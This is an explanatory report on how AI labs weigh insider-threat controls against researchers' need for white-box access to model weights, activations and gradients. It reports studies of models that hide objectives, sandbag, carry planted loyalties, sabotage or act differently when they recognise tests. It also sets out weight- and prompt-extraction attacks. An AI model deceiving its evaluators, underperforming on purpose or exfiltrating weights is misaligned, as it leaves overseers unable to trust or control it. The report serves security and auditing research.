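# Insider-Threat Controls and Researchers' Need for Deep Access to AI Models

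## Least privilege, insiders and white-box research

Insider-threat controls are the rules, checks and technical limits an organisation uses to guard against harm from people it has let in. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, need them because a model is a set of computer files, and one person with the right access could carry a copy away. The usual approach is to give everyone as little access as their job allows. This conflicts with some of the companies' own safety work. Interpretability researchers study how a model arrives at its outputs, and red teams attack a model to find out what harm it could do. Both need far more access than customers have, and often more than most of their colleagues have.

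### What there is to have access to

A language model takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts what comes next. It converts the tokens to numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the layer below. The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that training sets and that stay the same from one input to the next. Anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. Activations are the intermediate results, which the model computes anew for every token of every input.

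A gradient gives, for each weight or activation, how much some measured quantity (usually the model's error) would change if that number alone moved slightly. Training repeatedly computes gradients and uses them to adjust the weights. Researchers also compute gradients on a finished model to trace which of its parts an output depended on. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. A company that trains one model ends up storing a series of checkpoints, and the late ones are nearly as capable as the finished model.

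Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs, which is all a customer gets. White-box access means being able to read or change the model's internals, and there is evidence that it helps evaluators find faults that black-box tests miss. Researchers can have white-box access without holding a copy of the model if they send experiments to a server that has the weights and get only the results back. Much of the hope for a compromise between security and research access depends on this arrangement.

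### Insiders and the harm they do

Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. Need-to-know applies the same rule to information, which is shared only with people whose work requires it, whatever their rank or clearance. An engineer who maintains a computing cluster needs to be able to restart machines but doesn't need to read the model weights stored on them. A vice-president who can enter every room in the building may not need to know about an unreleased training method.

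An insider is anyone with authorised access, including employees, contractors, visiting evaluators and suppliers' staff. Four kinds of harm should be considered separately, because a control that stops one may do nothing to prevent another.

Theft means taking a copy to benefit oneself, a rival or a state. In *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, the Department of Justice announced the indictment of Linwei Ding over an alleged plan to steal AI trade secrets from Google. A thief needs only read access and a way to get the data out.

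Sabotage is changing the model, its training data or its code so that it misbehaves, perhaps only when a hidden trigger appears. IAPS's *AI Integrity* describes this as the neglected problem, since RAND's work has drawn attention to secrecy and market pressure keeps systems running. It gives the example of an outside security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who in 2025 put malicious text into public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from, which planted a way around the model's guardrails. An insider who can edit the training data directly would find this easier. Limiting outgoing data doesn't prevent sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't need to take any data out.

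Leaking means telling outsiders what the company wants kept confidential, and people often do it out of conviction. OpenAI has dismissed researchers over alleged leaks. Leaks are hard to catch by monitoring the network because they involve so little data.

Insiders can cause harm without intending to. Someone might leave a spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine or reveal too much at a conference. The 2022 breach of the password manager LastPass began with an outdated media program on one employee's home computer. A fix for the program had been available for more than two years.

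These categories overlap, and recruiters exploit that. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the security researcher Sella Nevo described how intelligence services approach a target. They usually build a story that fits what the person already believes, such as that AI should be open to all, that the company should be more candid about what its models can do, or that the whole field should slow down. They seldom offer a bribe to betray those beliefs. The employee may think the contact is a journalist. Small favours come first, and later serve as material for blackmail. Such beliefs are fairly common among people who choose to work on AI safety, so good character protects less than a manager might suppose.

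### Why the weights come first

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) shaped this field. RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, based the study largely on interviews with security and AI experts. The study starts with the weights for economic reasons. They condense the data, methods and computing that went into training, and the computing alone was then estimated to have cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief avoids nearly all of the expense. The thief also escapes the safeguards, because the company can no longer monitor use and further training can remove any refusals the company trained in.

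Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. They run to terabytes, whereas an engineer can carry the design of a model out in memory. RAND sorted defences into five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks.
- **SL2:** most professional attackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
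- **SL4:** most standard operations by the leading state-backed hacking groups and intelligence agencies.
- **SL5:** most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states, a level that RAND judged out of reach in 2024.

Least privilege appears on the list of measures from SL1 onwards. The threat model includes insiders only from SL3, and RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a company that has stopped at SL2.

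To counter insiders, RAND mainly recommended cutting the number of people with authorised access to the weights and hardening the interfaces through which everybody else uses them. Arithmetic from Nevo's interview shows why the number of people matters. If each of *n* people independently has probability *p* of keeping the weights safe, the chance that all of them do is *p* to the power *n*. When each person is trusted at 98 percent, the chance of no leak is about 82 percent with ten people, a little over a third with 50, and about a quarter of one percent with 300. For a company of 300 to have a 90 percent chance of no leak, each person would have to be about 99.965 percent reliable.

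The 98 percent figure is Nevo's illustration, and nobody has measured it. People are also not independent, because colleagues notice things, and Nevo emphasized a culture in which they report them. But for any *p* below 1, the risk still rises as more people have access, and in 2024 hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies that Nevo thought took security most seriously. Nevo granted that these people needed access for their jobs, and he named interpretability researchers among them.

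Hardened interfaces are meant to ease that. Someone who can use the weights only through software that prevents copying them out no longer counts toward *n*, or barely does. Nevo sketched three forms: a menu of pre-approved programs; freedom to run any code, with a cap on output; and an isolated room where people may do what they like with the weights but cannot take the data out. Nevo intended the room for rare cases and gave interpretability research as the example, but noted that experts disagree about whether such research needs to read the weights so freely.

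RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They disagreed just as strongly about output caps, which some considered inexpensive and very effective and others considered useless and ruinous to legitimate work. Experts who disagreed about whether the caps would harm legitimate work may well have had different users in mind.

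### What has changed since 2024

Two documents from 2026 build on this work, and both make research harder. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's security levels from weights to know-how, meaning the techniques that make models better or cheaper. A company can keep weights on a few servers, but know-how is spread across code, chat messages, slides and people's memories, and someone could learn some of the most valuable of it by overhearing a phone call. Their central principle is compartmentalization, which splits people, systems and information so that few individuals ever have the whole picture. They expect the higher levels to reduce productivity more than guarding weights does, because the restrictions apply even to everyday conversation. A researcher trying to explain why a model behaves as it does will often want to know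 how it was trained, which is the kind of information compartmentalization is meant to restrict.

The other document, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is a draft standard for the top level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues worked with security staff from AI companies and former government officials on what a company would have to begin building now to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their design puts the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", sealed zones inside a network that itself has no outside connection, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each step. The draft also counts AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as insider threats, but leaves the specific defences to later versions.

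Thiergart and colleagues say that mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's computations in detail, needs direct access to the weights, as do training and running the model. They therefore place this research inside the enclaves, where code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it can run. Researchers would need approval for every new piece of code, though their work consists largely of writing new code. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level.

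### The threat in 2026

The most public insider case so far involved a hidden audio recorder rather than model weights. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the recorder on about 30 September 2026 in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. Meetings in that room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025. He had no authority to use the room, but cameras had recorded him near it on several dates. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations.

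ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reported that prosecutors later added that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI venture, and that a Saudi military official had paid for his family's flight out of the country the day after the arrest. Prosecutors have not said what the recordings were for. The defence says Alfozan had bought one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for a stay during paternity leave, and always meant to return. The allegations have not yet been tested at trial. If they are true, the rule about who could enter the room was sound, but nothing enforced it at the door.

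Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). They also said that most of the company's code sat in a single repository, where anyone with access could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size once gave some protection, but AI agents can now sift through it. A court filing in the Alfozan case alleges a similar but smaller search, in which Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. OpenAI said that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights. One of Reuters' sources said the company moved a quarter of its production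 engineers to security infrastructure in August.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Financial Times reporting that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and tented spaces. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has hired from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its own staff, and it warns in its stock-market filing of applicants who seek jobs under false identities. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses the superintelligence laboratory.

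### A million prompts

DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, reported that researchers think the case shows the need for tighter controls on what employees can access. If these controls apply equally to all employees, they will restrict safety teams too.

Suppose an interpretability researcher wants to know whether a model internally represents that it is being tested. The researcher plans to run a million prompts, save the activations of every layer, and look for patterns on a separate research machine. If prompts average 500 tokens and the model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, the saved activations will take up 1,000,000 × 500 × 100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes, or one petabyte (a thousand terabytes).

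A researcher might ask to transfer a thousand terabytes of data, in a format no human can read, out of the company's most sensitive system. If the model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief could hide a complete copy in that transfer and increase its size by only 0.2 percent. A security officer could cap the transfer rate at 100 bits per second, an example Nevo gave. Stealing the weights would then take about 5,000 years, but the researcher's data would take about 2.5 million years to arrive.

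## Working out what access each research method needs

The researcher in the example asked for a petabyte because they planned to save everything and decide later what to use. A security officer can do little with such a request except grant or refuse it. The first step in reconciling the two sides is therefore to turn "I need the model" into a list of operations that can each have their own limit, such as reading certain activations, changing others, computing a gradient or searching a dataset.

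### Seven methods taken apart

A linear probe tests whether a model's activations carry a particular piece of information. The researcher collects activations from prompts of two known kinds, such as honest and dishonest answers. The researcher then fits coefficients *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for one kind and negative for the other, where *h* is the list of activations for one token at one layer. With 10,000 activations per token at each layer, the probe has 10,001 adjustable numbers, and a few thousand prompts are often enough to fit it.

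A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions and rewrites each *h* as a sum of a few of them. People can often name a direction, such as "criticism of government". Training an autoencoder requires a large volume of activations, and those for a billion tokens at a single layer take up 20 terabytes. Very few are needed to use an autoencoder that is already trained. For example, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) applied existing autoencoders to 50 prompts at one layer. Researchers should therefore request access for training and for use separately.

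Both methods can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the activations. In activation patching, the researcher runs prompt A and saves an activation, then runs prompt B with the saved value in place of B's own and measures how much the output changes. Steering replaces an activation *h* with *h + αv*, where *v* is typically the difference between activations on contrasting prompts and *α* sets the strength.

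Patching every component of a large model one at a time would take an enormous number of runs, so gradient attribution estimates all the effects together. If *m* is the output being measured, replacing prompt B's activation with prompt A's changes *m* by roughly (*h*<sub>A</sub> − *h*<sub>B</sub>)·∂*m*/∂*h*, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every component. Circuit tracing uses such estimates to build a graph of which internal features influence which others in producing an answer. It needs activations and gradients from throughout the network, so it is the hardest of these methods to support with narrow access.

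Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, which changes the weights. Researchers use it to bring out abilities that a model has but does not display. Comparing checkpoints can be as simple as sending each one the same prompts and reading the answers. Searching the training data requires no access to the model.

| Method | Question it answers | Least access that serves | What can stay out of reach |
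|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Do the activations carry this information? | Read a few layers on a few thousand labelled prompts | Weights, gradients, other layers |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which concepts are active here? | To train: read a layer in bulk. To use: read that layer on chosen prompts | Weights, the model's gradients |
| Activation patching and steering | Does the model use this information? | Read and write at named layers, see outputs | Weights, gradients |
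| Gradient attribution and circuit tracing | Which components produced this output? | Activations and gradients across many layers, computed on the server | A copy of the weights |
| Fine-tuning | Can the model do more than it shows? | Submit examples, query the altered model | Both sets of weights, activations |
| Checkpoint comparison | When did this behaviour appear? | Send prompts to several checkpoints | Copies of the checkpoints |
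| Training-data search | Where could the model have learned this? | Query an index, receive a limited number of passages | The model, the data in bulk |

These are minimums for a researcher who already knows what to look for.

### One project worked through

The petabyte project asked whether a model internally represents that it is being tested. The table breaks it into three operations.

The researcher begins with 2,000 labelled prompts, half resembling tests and half resembling ordinary use, and reads the last token's activations at ten layers. At 10,000 two-byte values per layer, the activations take up 400 megabytes. They stay on a machine beside the model while the researcher fits a probe for each layer. The best probe then runs on the million prompts and returns a four-byte score for each, or four megabytes in total.

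A high probe score shows only that the information is present in the model's activations. To see whether it affects behaviour, the researcher takes 500 test scenarios, runs each with and without steering against the probe's direction, and compares the answers. At 500 tokens each and about four bytes a token, the 1,000 answers total about two megabytes of text.

Six megabytes, instead of a petabyte, now have to leave the protected system. Under Nevo's example cap of 100 bits per second, that takes five to six days. Even the 400 megabytes of activations would have taken a year, so the reduction depends on training the probes inside that system. The researcher also needs permission to write to activations, which was not in the original request.

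### What deeper access has found

Researchers were arguing that outsiders need more than a model's inputs and outputs before most of the evidence for this existed. In 2023 Bucknall and Trager investigated what access outside researchers needed and what company interfaces then offered. They favoured "structured access", in which researchers can do more through an interface than customers can, but the company keeps the weights. Casper and colleagues made the wider case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Auditors can test only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so black-box results depend heavily on which prompts they try, and black-box methods had proved unreliable at finding backdoors. White-box access lets auditors attack the model through its internals, inspect its mechanisms and fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues also asked for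 documentation and data, and argued that companies could limit the security risk by providing access through interfaces or having auditors work on site.

Researchers have since tested this with auditing games, in which one group plants a fault in a model and others look for it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to keep this objective secret. Three of the four teams that investigated had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and analysis of the data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

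Every winning team had both the weights and the data, so the result cannot show which of them mattered. AI agents later replayed the game many times. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent won 13 percent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised that to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and search of the training data were both key to winning. In one run, the agent used interpretability to develop a suspicion that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by asking questions. Anthropic had developed the agent on this game, so the percentages may not apply to other games.

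*AuditBench* is a broader test, and its results are much less favourable to white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a covert preference for Russia's interests, in 56 variants of an open model. An AI investigator tried each variant 16 times with each set of tools. With chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. With the best tool, which used a second model to write many passages for the target to continue as plain text, it reached 58 percent. Some variants had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker form of training against confessing. On these, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger form, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Steering towards honesty did the most harm, because steered models often admitted to faults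 they did not have, which led the investigator to follow false leads.

The two results can be reconciled because Marks and colleagues also used documents to teach their model its objective, and white-box tools helped with models trained that way in *AuditBench*. Nobody knows which training method best imitates a fault that arises by accident. Some of the failures came from the investigator agent rather than its tools. In one case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent did not work out that the model was writing fixed answers to pass test cases.

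The winning "black-box" tools also offered more than a chat window does. They let the investigator write the opening of the model's reply, have the model generate the user's next message, or drop the chat format. A company can allow all of this without exposing any activations, so it is sensible to grant this access first.

Fine-tuning has a better record against sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The three benign models could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, the team had classified one model correctly. With permission to train the models and another 80 hours, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than chance.

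Yet training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved benign models too, so a jump in the score did not show which models were sandbagging. This hardly matters to an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be and so needs only the restored score.

Researchers can find some faults without access to a model's internals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran about 2,100 automated test conversations on each of five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic openly. A human reviewer identified all five correctly within two hours, mostly by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The automated audit on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

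Behavioural testing did far worse against a fault that rarely shows. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five black-box techniques did not detect a planted loyalty in any trial, even when the auditors knew what activated it. Detection rose modestly once they knew whom the model served. The auditors had lacked a fact about the model's purpose, and training records are a more obvious place to look for that than activations.

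Together, the games offer little evidence that more access generally helps researchers find more. Access to training data and fine-tuning has produced clearer successes than reading activations, and an interface can provide both without exposing the weights. A request for white-box access is more convincing if the researcher names the fault they hope to find and explains why they would miss it using text alone.

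### Models that recognise tests

Models increasingly notice when they are being tested, which is the best current explanation for why text alone would miss something. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to two early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* points out that Apollo cited the model's awareness of being evaluated as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

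Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Evaluators can check the model's written reasoning for signs of recognition, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. In Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model, the written reasoning showed awareness 0.8 percent of the time, while tools that read activations found unwritten awareness 6.5 percent of the time.

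Apollo also has evidence that models behave differently when they recognise they are being evaluated. In a project with OpenAI, researchers edited o3's reasoning. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when they removed thoughts about being evaluated, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent when they inserted such thoughts.

This is a strong case for deeper access, though it rests on very different operations. In the o3 experiment, researchers needed to see and edit reasoning text and let the model continue, but they didn't need activations. The Mythos figures required reading activations, or at least receiving scores from a tool that reads them. Apollo also wants evaluators to have "steerable endpoints", versions of a model in which the company has already turned down the internal signal for being tested. An evaluator could use one without seeing the steering vector.

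Apollo Research also argues that training suppresses internal signals less easily than visible behaviour. That may be true, but the red team in the sandbagging game taught models habits that triggered false alarms in probes, so probe scores warrant as much suspicion as transcripts.

Apollo's most practical proposal is that outside evaluators should get access functionally equivalent to what a company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. The company's internal evaluation plan would then be the first draft of the list of operations.

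### Three access levels

Policymakers have wanted something simpler than a list of access needs for each project. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches them to three standards in the code.

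| Level | Main access to the model | Main information | Working days | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries before release, checkpoints, versions trained without refusals, written reasoning, safety filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, safety measures | At least 20 | Best practice |
| AL2, grey-box | AL1 plus fine-tuning, control of sampling, probabilities of output tokens, responses of safety filters | AL1 plus tool settings and evaluation methods | At least 20 | State of the art |
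| AL3, white-box | AL2 plus activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, full access to safety filters | AL2 plus detailed make-up of the training data, full internal evaluation reports | More than 20 | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues thought companies could clearly provide AL2. They found no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model, and noted that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week with the model.

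The levels are useful for describing how much access an evaluator had, but they work poorly as permissions. A researcher who wants to fit one linear probe needs activations, which first become available at AL3, but AL3 also includes gradients, custom training and the company's safety filters. Under least privilege, the researcher would get the activations without the rest. Charnock and colleagues allow for this by describing their underlying taxonomy as a menu and saying that companies need not offer the same depth in every respect.

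### Job titles and open-ended work

The most common mistake in this step is to specify access by job title rather than by operation. A rule like "Interpretability researchers may read the weights" is easy to administer, but it gives the person fitting a probe the same access as the person tracing circuits. The draft SL5 standard comes close to this mistake when it puts all mechanistic interpretability inside the weight enclaves.

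Letting everyone with the same job title copy the weights increases the risk of a leak. If 30 people hold the title and each is 98 percent reliable, Nevo's illustrative figure, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is about 55 percent. If only three need a copy for their work, and an interface actually prevents the other 27 from making one, the chance is about 94 percent.

Readers also can't always tell from a title that the research needs access to more than the model. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about whether a model subverts its developers. One is that training did not reward subversion, and another is that the model never attempted it during internal use. The evidence for these two claims is largely in training data and usage logs, so an evaluator with every activation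 but no logs would still be unable to verify them.

Access needs are harder to work out for exploratory research, because an honest researcher may not know which layer matters until looking at several. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the raw output of white-box tools was too long and noisy for their investigator to use, and they needed repeated trials to build filters that helped. A strict access list would have required a new request for every trial.

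Much of that trial and error can happen on models whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which both *AuditBench* and the sandbagging game used. A researcher can develop a method on such a model and then bring a short list of experiments to the protected one. The method may not transfer, however, and some questions concern training data that only the company has.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) suggests several ways a company can start small when giving outside evaluators access to its training runs. The company can open an old training run, whose secrets have lost much of their value. It can share only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Or the evaluator can send instructions for an AI grader, and the company can run the grader over its data and return the scores, perhaps with the highest-scoring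 examples. Apollo Research concedes that improving those instructions will almost certainly require seeing some raw data.

The evaluator also loses some privacy when the company runs the tests. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have secrets of their own, such as test questions that stop being useful once a developer has seen them.

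For exploratory work inside a company, a grant can also cap the amount of data a researcher reads instead of listing the permitted operations. A researcher might be allowed to read up to ten gigabytes of activations a week, from any layer, on a machine within the protected network. In the example model, that allows 500,000 readings, each of one token at one layer, which is more than twenty times what the probe-fitting stage used. If the system logs which layers the researcher reads, the company can later use the log to list the operations for a narrower grant.

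## Working out what each kind of access gives away

Once a company knows which operations a researcher needs, it has to judge how much harm would follow if the results reached a rival or a foreign intelligence service. A single project can produce a 40-kilobyte probe, a page of test scores and several terabytes of activations, and the size of each file is a poor guide to how much harm leaking it would do.

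A better measure is how much computing a thief would still need to obtain an equivalent model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) studies models that many strangers train together, where any participant might try to steal the result. It divides the computing a thief needs by the computing that training took. The ratio is close to zero for someone with the complete weights. The paper's system splits a model into pieces and keeps altering them, so that pieces collected at different times don't fit together. A thief who tried to join such pieces by further training needed at least 60 percent of the tokens required to train from scratch.

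This ratio covers only copying. People can also misuse a model they haven't copied, or read confidential prompts in data saved from it. Whether the company can stop the harm also matters, since it can close an account in minutes but can't recall a copied file.

### Recovering weights from activations

Activations can reveal information about a model's weights, even though nobody can run a model with activations alone. The basic operation in a layer is *y = Wx*, where *x* is the list of input numbers, *y* is the list of output numbers and *W* is a table of weights. Someone who sees both *x* and *y* can treat each pair as a set of equations with the weights as the unknowns.

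Suppose *W* has two rows, (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*). The input (1, 1) produces the output (3, 2), and the input (1, −1) produces (1, −4). Then:

- *a* + *b* = 3 and *a* − *b* = 1, so *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.
- *c* + *d* = 2 and *c* − *d* = −4, so *c* = −1 and *d* = 3.

Two pairs were enough to find all four weights. The inputs have to be independent. Using (2, 2) instead of (1, −1) would have added no information, because its output is double the first one. In general, *n* independent pairs determine a table with *n* inputs. If the inputs are the columns of *X* and the outputs are the columns of *Y*, then *W = YX*<sup>−1</sup>. A table with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs holds about 67 million weights, and 8,192 exact pairs determine them all. Rounding raises the number needed above 8,192, but a billion tokens would supply about 120,000 times that many.

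A full model is much harder to recover. Between its tables of weights are nonlinear steps that rescale numbers, suppress some of them and set how much each token influences the others, so the equations no longer separate neatly. Rounding errors also grow from step to step. And researchers tend to save activations at only one place in each layer, which seldom captures both the input and the output of the same table.

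These obstacles are shrinking. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered a working equivalent of a complete transformer block, the unit that language models repeat from layer to layer. They chose the input vectors and saw only the output vector for the last token. Their largest block had about a million parameters, and the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than one percent even in 16-bit arithmetic. At that size the attack took 0.26 to 0.47 queries per parameter.

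The blocks were synthetic, and the attackers knew the architecture. A frontier model with a trillion parameters and 100 layers would have about ten billion parameters per block. At the same ratio of queries to parameters, a block that size would take roughly three to five billion queries. But the ratio fell as the blocks grew. Counting equations alone gives a minimum of about 1.2 million queries at width 8,192, and nobody has shown where the real number lies between these figures.

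A researcher with permission to write activations at one layer and read them at the next can feed raw vectors into the middle of a model, which customers can't do. A company that grants write access for steering or activation patching should therefore count the runs and pair neighbouring layers only when there is a reason to. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) similarly separates attacks that use outputs alone from its own results, which it calls "assisted extraction" because its experiments used gradients, hidden activations and the true weights of earlier layers.

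The number of activations also matters. The probe project described earlier read 2,000 activations per layer from a model of width 10,000, too few to determine even one full-width table. The original plan to save everything would have collected 500 million per layer.

### Prompts and training choices in the activations

Saved activations can also reveal the text that produced them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that under standard conditions two different prompts almost never produce the same activations. They found no match in billions of comparisons on six models. They also built a method that reconstructs the exact prompt, one token at a time, by checking which candidate token reproduces the saved activations.

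The method requires the activations for every token at some layer and the ability to run the same model. An outsider who steals a file of activations may not be able to run the model, but an insider often can. Recovering a prompt from the last token's activations alone is possible in principle, though Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient way of doing it to future work. A company should therefore protect activations from customer conversations as carefully as the conversations themselves, but activations from public web pages don't carry the same risk.

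Comparing activations from two versions of a model can expose how the company trained it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking. The method averages the change in activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, then translates that change into words or adds it back to the model to influence its answers. Compared with an AI agent that could only chat with the models, an agent that also had these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

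Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. Commercial training is also far more varied than the training in these experiments, so it probably leaves a fainter trace. Still, a researcher who compares neighbouring checkpoints may learn something about the training recipe without seeing any training data.

### Output probabilities and gradients

At the end of its computation, a language model multiplies its final activations by a table of weights to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. In 2024 some companies let customers see the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose.

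*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model's lists of token scores are enough to recover its last layer. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but the model computes their scores from a final list of only a few thousand activations. The score lists can therefore vary in only a few thousand independent ways, and counting those ways gives the model's width. The same lists can be used to recover the last layer's table of weights, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

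With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two older models, ada for about $4 and babbage for about $12. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for about $200 and $800, and OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths. They estimated that extracting the full last layers of those two versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Restricting such settings also hinders research, because researchers had used the score adjustments to control what models generate and to imitate fine-tuning.

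In a trillion-parameter model with width 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one layer contains about 0.8 billion parameters, less than a tenth of one percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover more than that layer. Zheng and colleagues have since recovered a whole block, but they used raw vectors as inputs, which a text interface doesn't accept.

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) independently reports the same weakness and argues that its benefits outweigh the harm. Customers can use the probabilities as a signature to detect when a company has changed a model. An outside evaluator could use such a signature to check that the company released the model it had submitted for testing.

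Probabilities also carry information about the input. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed pictures to three open models and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a blue sphere. The scores for "yes" and "no" mainly reflected things that affected the answer, such as blur. When given more of the top scores, simple probes could recover the sphere's size and material, which nobody had asked about. This matters when the person reading the scores isn't the person who supplied the input.

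Someone who wants to build a rival product may not need weights or probabilities, because they can train another model on the original model's answers. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that each query in such an attack can look plausible, so a company has to monitor traffic over time. That monitoring could easily flag a safety researcher's million-prompt job too.

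Gradients reveal more per query than outputs do. If a model's output is *w·x*, the gradient with respect to *x* is *w*, so a single query reveals every weight. For a simple two-layer network, *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) shows that gradients reduce the number of queries needed to reconstruct it by a factor roughly equal to the number of input features.

Gradients with respect to the weights carry a different risk. For one token passing through *y = Wx*, this gradient is the gradient at *y* multiplied by *x*, so it contains the input activations up to a scaling factor. It also has one number per weight, so a full set exports as a file about as large as the model. Researchers who trace which components mattered usually need only one estimated effect per component, which the server can calculate before discarding the gradients.

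### When the data outweighs the model

At width 8,192 and two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a billion tokens take up about 16 terabytes (1,000,000,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes). A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. One layer's activations reach that size after about 61 million tokens, or about 122,000 prompts of 500 tokens.

Real projects are even larger. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a set of sparse autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models, required about 20 pebibytes (about 23 petabytes) of saved activations. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) involved storing about 110 petabytes to study models of at most 27 billion parameters. The largest of those models takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the stored data was about two million times its size.

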